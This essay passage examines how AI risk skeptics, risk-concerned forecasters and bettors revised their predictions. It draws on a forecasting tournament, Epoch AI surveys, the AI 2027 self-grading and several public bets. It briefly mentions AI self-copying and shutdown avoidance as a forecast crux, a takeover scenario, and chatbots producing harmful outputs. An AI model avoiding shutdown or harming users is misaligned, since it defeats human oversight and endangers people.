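The 11 risk skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament. The 11 risk-concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the risk skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the risk-concerned participants a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views.

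| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Risk-concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Measured in percentage points, nearly all the movement came from the risk-concerned. Measured in odds, the two groups' changes were much closer in size: the median risk skeptic went up by a fifth and the median risk-concerned participant went down by a quarter. But the risk skeptics' mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other side.

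Six of the risk-concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. These three changed their probability of catastrophe, not just its date, because they had learned something about the world. This counts against the asymmetry, though it comes from only three people.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. One reader, commenting on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who points out that it has never happened. Another reader agreed, but replied that if a long argument can't persuade people chosen for their good forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough.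 The second reader also said that the risk-concerned had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Both points are fair, but the superforecasters' record on AI milestones is a reason not to defer to them too much.

### What they agreed would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They said how likely each event was and what they would believe if it happened. Tetlock used the same kind of advance commitment to measure how much hedgehogs and foxes updated.

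| Event by 2030 | Chance, risk-concerned | Chance, risk skeptics | Catastrophe estimate if it happens, risk-concerned | Catastrophe estimate if it happens, risk skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever anyone types, and theory explains why | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.1% |
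| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

All the figures are medians. The question about copying and shutdown was the best one for bringing the groups together, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of that would come from the risk-concerned worrying less if evaluators didn't find these abilities. If evaluators did find them, the risk skeptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

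Some of this stubbornness follows from arithmetic. By the two-way constraint, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. A person with a view at either extreme should expect most evidence to barely change it.

The risk-concerned did name results that would reassure them. A model that nobody could provoke into describing violence would cut their median to 8%, which is close to the test Vojta Kovarik proposed in the dispute about MIRI. But each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves, in the skeptics' case other superforecasters, would change their minds. Looking to peers may be sensible if each group trusts them to notice good evidence, but nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

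The answers about hypothetical events were also unstable. One question asked how likely a catastrophe would be after two AI disasters in a row, the second larger than the first. The risk-concerned gave a median estimate of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, their median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate.

The mathematics question is the most useful one because it now has an answer. It covered the Millennium Prize problems and Hilbert's unsolved problems, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The risk skeptics had thought a solution twice as likely as the risk-concerned participants had. Neither group expected the outcome to change its estimate of the risk much. The median risk-concerned participant put the risk at 20% if a problem was solved and about 24% if none was, while the median skeptic put it at 0.12%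 and 0.10%.

A risk skeptic from this group who is unmoved by the Riemann proof is therefore responding as they predicted. These answers also conflict with Yudkowsky's claim that the proof was the obvious early warning of dangerous AI, since people who shared his worry didn't treat it that way in 2023. But respondents spent only about ten minutes on the question, and they may learn more from a proof in 2026 than they would have from one in 2030.

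### Forecasters who expect AGI soon

The research organization Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Many respondents were therefore concerned about risk and also enthusiasts, or close to it.

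| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
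| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks. People who expect AGI soon don't always exaggerate, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. They did worse on danger, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. A company that publishes its own danger ratings can also remove a milestone before anyone reaches it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast about it.

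Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that a person can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still expect AGI to take decades if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-founders at Mechanize, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree largely on this point. Correct benchmark forecasts could not settle their disagreement, because both men could make the same ones.

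### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027, improves itself and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, with possibly fatal results for humanity. The scenario includes many numbers so that people can check its predictions. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the scenario's descriptions of the world had held up.

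The 65% comes from averaging the predictions by category, which they did because seven of the 15 were about computing power. This made their record look worse, since counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding task that AI can do had grown at 104% of the pace in their model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

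They then used the result to move the date. When the scenario came out, the start of 2027 was 21 months away. At 65% of the speed, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff puts the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts had also moved later during 2025. At publication, their rough median for an AI better than the best human programmers was 2028. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

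This is the clearest example of the kind of revision that the risk-concerned are said to make under the asymmetry, because the date changed but the danger didn't. It is also legitimate, and a fair use of the "right, but early" defense, because it included new dates and specific measures to watch in 2026. One was the leading company's annual revenue, which was expected to reach $55 billion by 2026. Anthropic's run rate had passed $80 billion by the end of October, so that measure, at least, now points to a faster pace.

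Their grading is less informative about danger. The scenario included a prediction that in late 2025 ordinary users would no longer see incidents as extreme as those in 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling someone to die. They list Grok's antisemitic posts as a possible counterexample. They had written in advance that the prediction didn't cover behavior that users deliberately provoked, and they admit they can't tell how far this exception applies. Even a clear verdict on Grok would be weak evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would kill people, and a slower pace is even weaker evidence.

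### Three bets

A bet requires both sides to say in advance what will count, so it should make goalpost shifting harder. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has no result yet, but three earlier bets each have a winner or a likely winner.

Barnett took part in two of them, on opposite sides of the argument about speed. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who also later co-founded Mechanize, offered an even bet to people who expected AGI soon. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the terms, under which the pair would win if at most one of seven things happened before 2026. These included scores above 90% on MATH and above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a training run costing about $1 billion, a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any.

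Models passed 90% on MATH well before the deadline, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, so on a natural reading they lost, though the bet's terms leave some room for argument. The bet specified the IMO Grand Challenge, which requires proofs that a computer can check, while the best-known results in 2025 came from systems that wrote in ordinary language. A faulty answer key in a single MMLU subject could also keep a very good model below the bet's 80% threshold.

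Neither man needed those excuses. By early 2025 one of them had written on the Manifold page that they would very probably lose. He said his timelines "were simply too long" and that he hadn't noticed that existing trends already implied they would lose. He changed the date, as the risk-concerned supposedly do, and didn't argue that the tests had turned out to be meaningless.

Their later forecasts show how far their views changed. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for one of the field's top journals. Barnett had become much more confident about what AI would be able to do, and he expected the *AI 2027* story to look roughly right until about 2029. He still doubted that AI would transform the economy so soon, and didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then.

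Barnett's other bet was with Caplan. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course, and it got a D. He bet that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan had posted the exam and model answers online, so readers suspected that they were in GPT-4's training data. He tried a newer exam, and GPT-4 got an A on that too.

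The bet is still open, and the two exams so far are fewer than the five it requires. But in early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan only a 7% chance of winning. He had already changed his mind in public about AI's ability, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. That gave him little reason to regret his bet with Yudkowsky, because an AI can be good at economics exams without being about to end the world.

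In the third bet, the apparent winner caused a real dispute. In 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. They chose five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. For Alexander to win, an AI had to get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts, for three of the five prompts, by June 2025.

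After three months, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. But Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Readers also thought he had scored some pictures too generously, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again with pictures from ChatGPT, which could draw people.

Alexander, who is concerned about AI risk and expected fast progress, briefly relaxed a test's terms in 2022 to keep his conclusion. His readers could catch this because the terms were written down. But the terms covered only the pictures, so Vitor could lose the $100 and still deny that the model understood what it had drawn.

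### What people revise

These cases give the asymmetry only weak support. *AI 2027* fits it well. Barnett and Besiroglu don't, because they doubted that AGI was close and responded to losing by changing a date. Nor do the risk-concerned participants who became less worried about catastrophe because governments had started to act.

Enthusiasts also push back their predicted dates. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk saying in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

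What people revise seems to depend mostly on what they claimed. Musk and *AI 2027* gave dates, which could be changed later. Hofstadter and LeCun made claims about what a task requires, and when a machine did the task, changing a date couldn't make those claims right. If more capability skeptics made dated forecasts, more of them would probably respond as Barnett and Besiroglu did. The same collection includes a dated forecast by Jessica Taylor, who predicted in 2023 that AI might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at similar puzzles that people find easy. A system that could solve only that puzzle would not have contradicted her prediction, but she marked it false and said she had underestimated language models.

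Famous cases are also a poor sample of how either side behaves. Critics quote Marcus and Yudkowsky because both have made bold claims for years and rarely drop them quietly. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI, but it warns of a related sampling problem, since people who expect something impressive next year are more likely to announce it.

A list of milestones fixed in advance avoids some of this selection. In 2016 researchers surveyed machine learning experts about 32 narrow tasks, and in 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities checked their forecasts. The forecasts implied about nine of the tasks would be possible by then, and Rethink Priorities counted ten. AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding but behind in robotics and games. The experts had thought it more likely than not that AI would beat the best human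 players at Angry Birds by 2020, but it still hadn't in 2023, and hardly anyone writes articles about that failure.

Even the count of ten was uncertain. The reviewer's 90% range was 7 to 15, and he changed his verdict on two tasks after readers objected. One was the computer game StarCraft, where the answer depended on whether "the best human players" meant top professionals or the single best player. If people can't agree that a machine has passed a test, they will have even more trouble agreeing on whether someone has reinterpreted what passing it meant.

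None of these studies recorded what the same people thought a milestone meant before and after a machine passed it, so they can't measure the asymmetry directly. Rosenberg and colleagues could now do this for at least one milestone. They have their 22 participants' 2023 answers about AI solving a famous mathematics problem, and they could ask the same people how much the 2026 proofs have changed their estimates. The risk skeptics should report almost no change, as they predicted. If the risk-concerned say the proofs have made them much more worried, they will have changed what they think the milestone means, which is the kind of revision expected of capability skeptics under the asymmetry.
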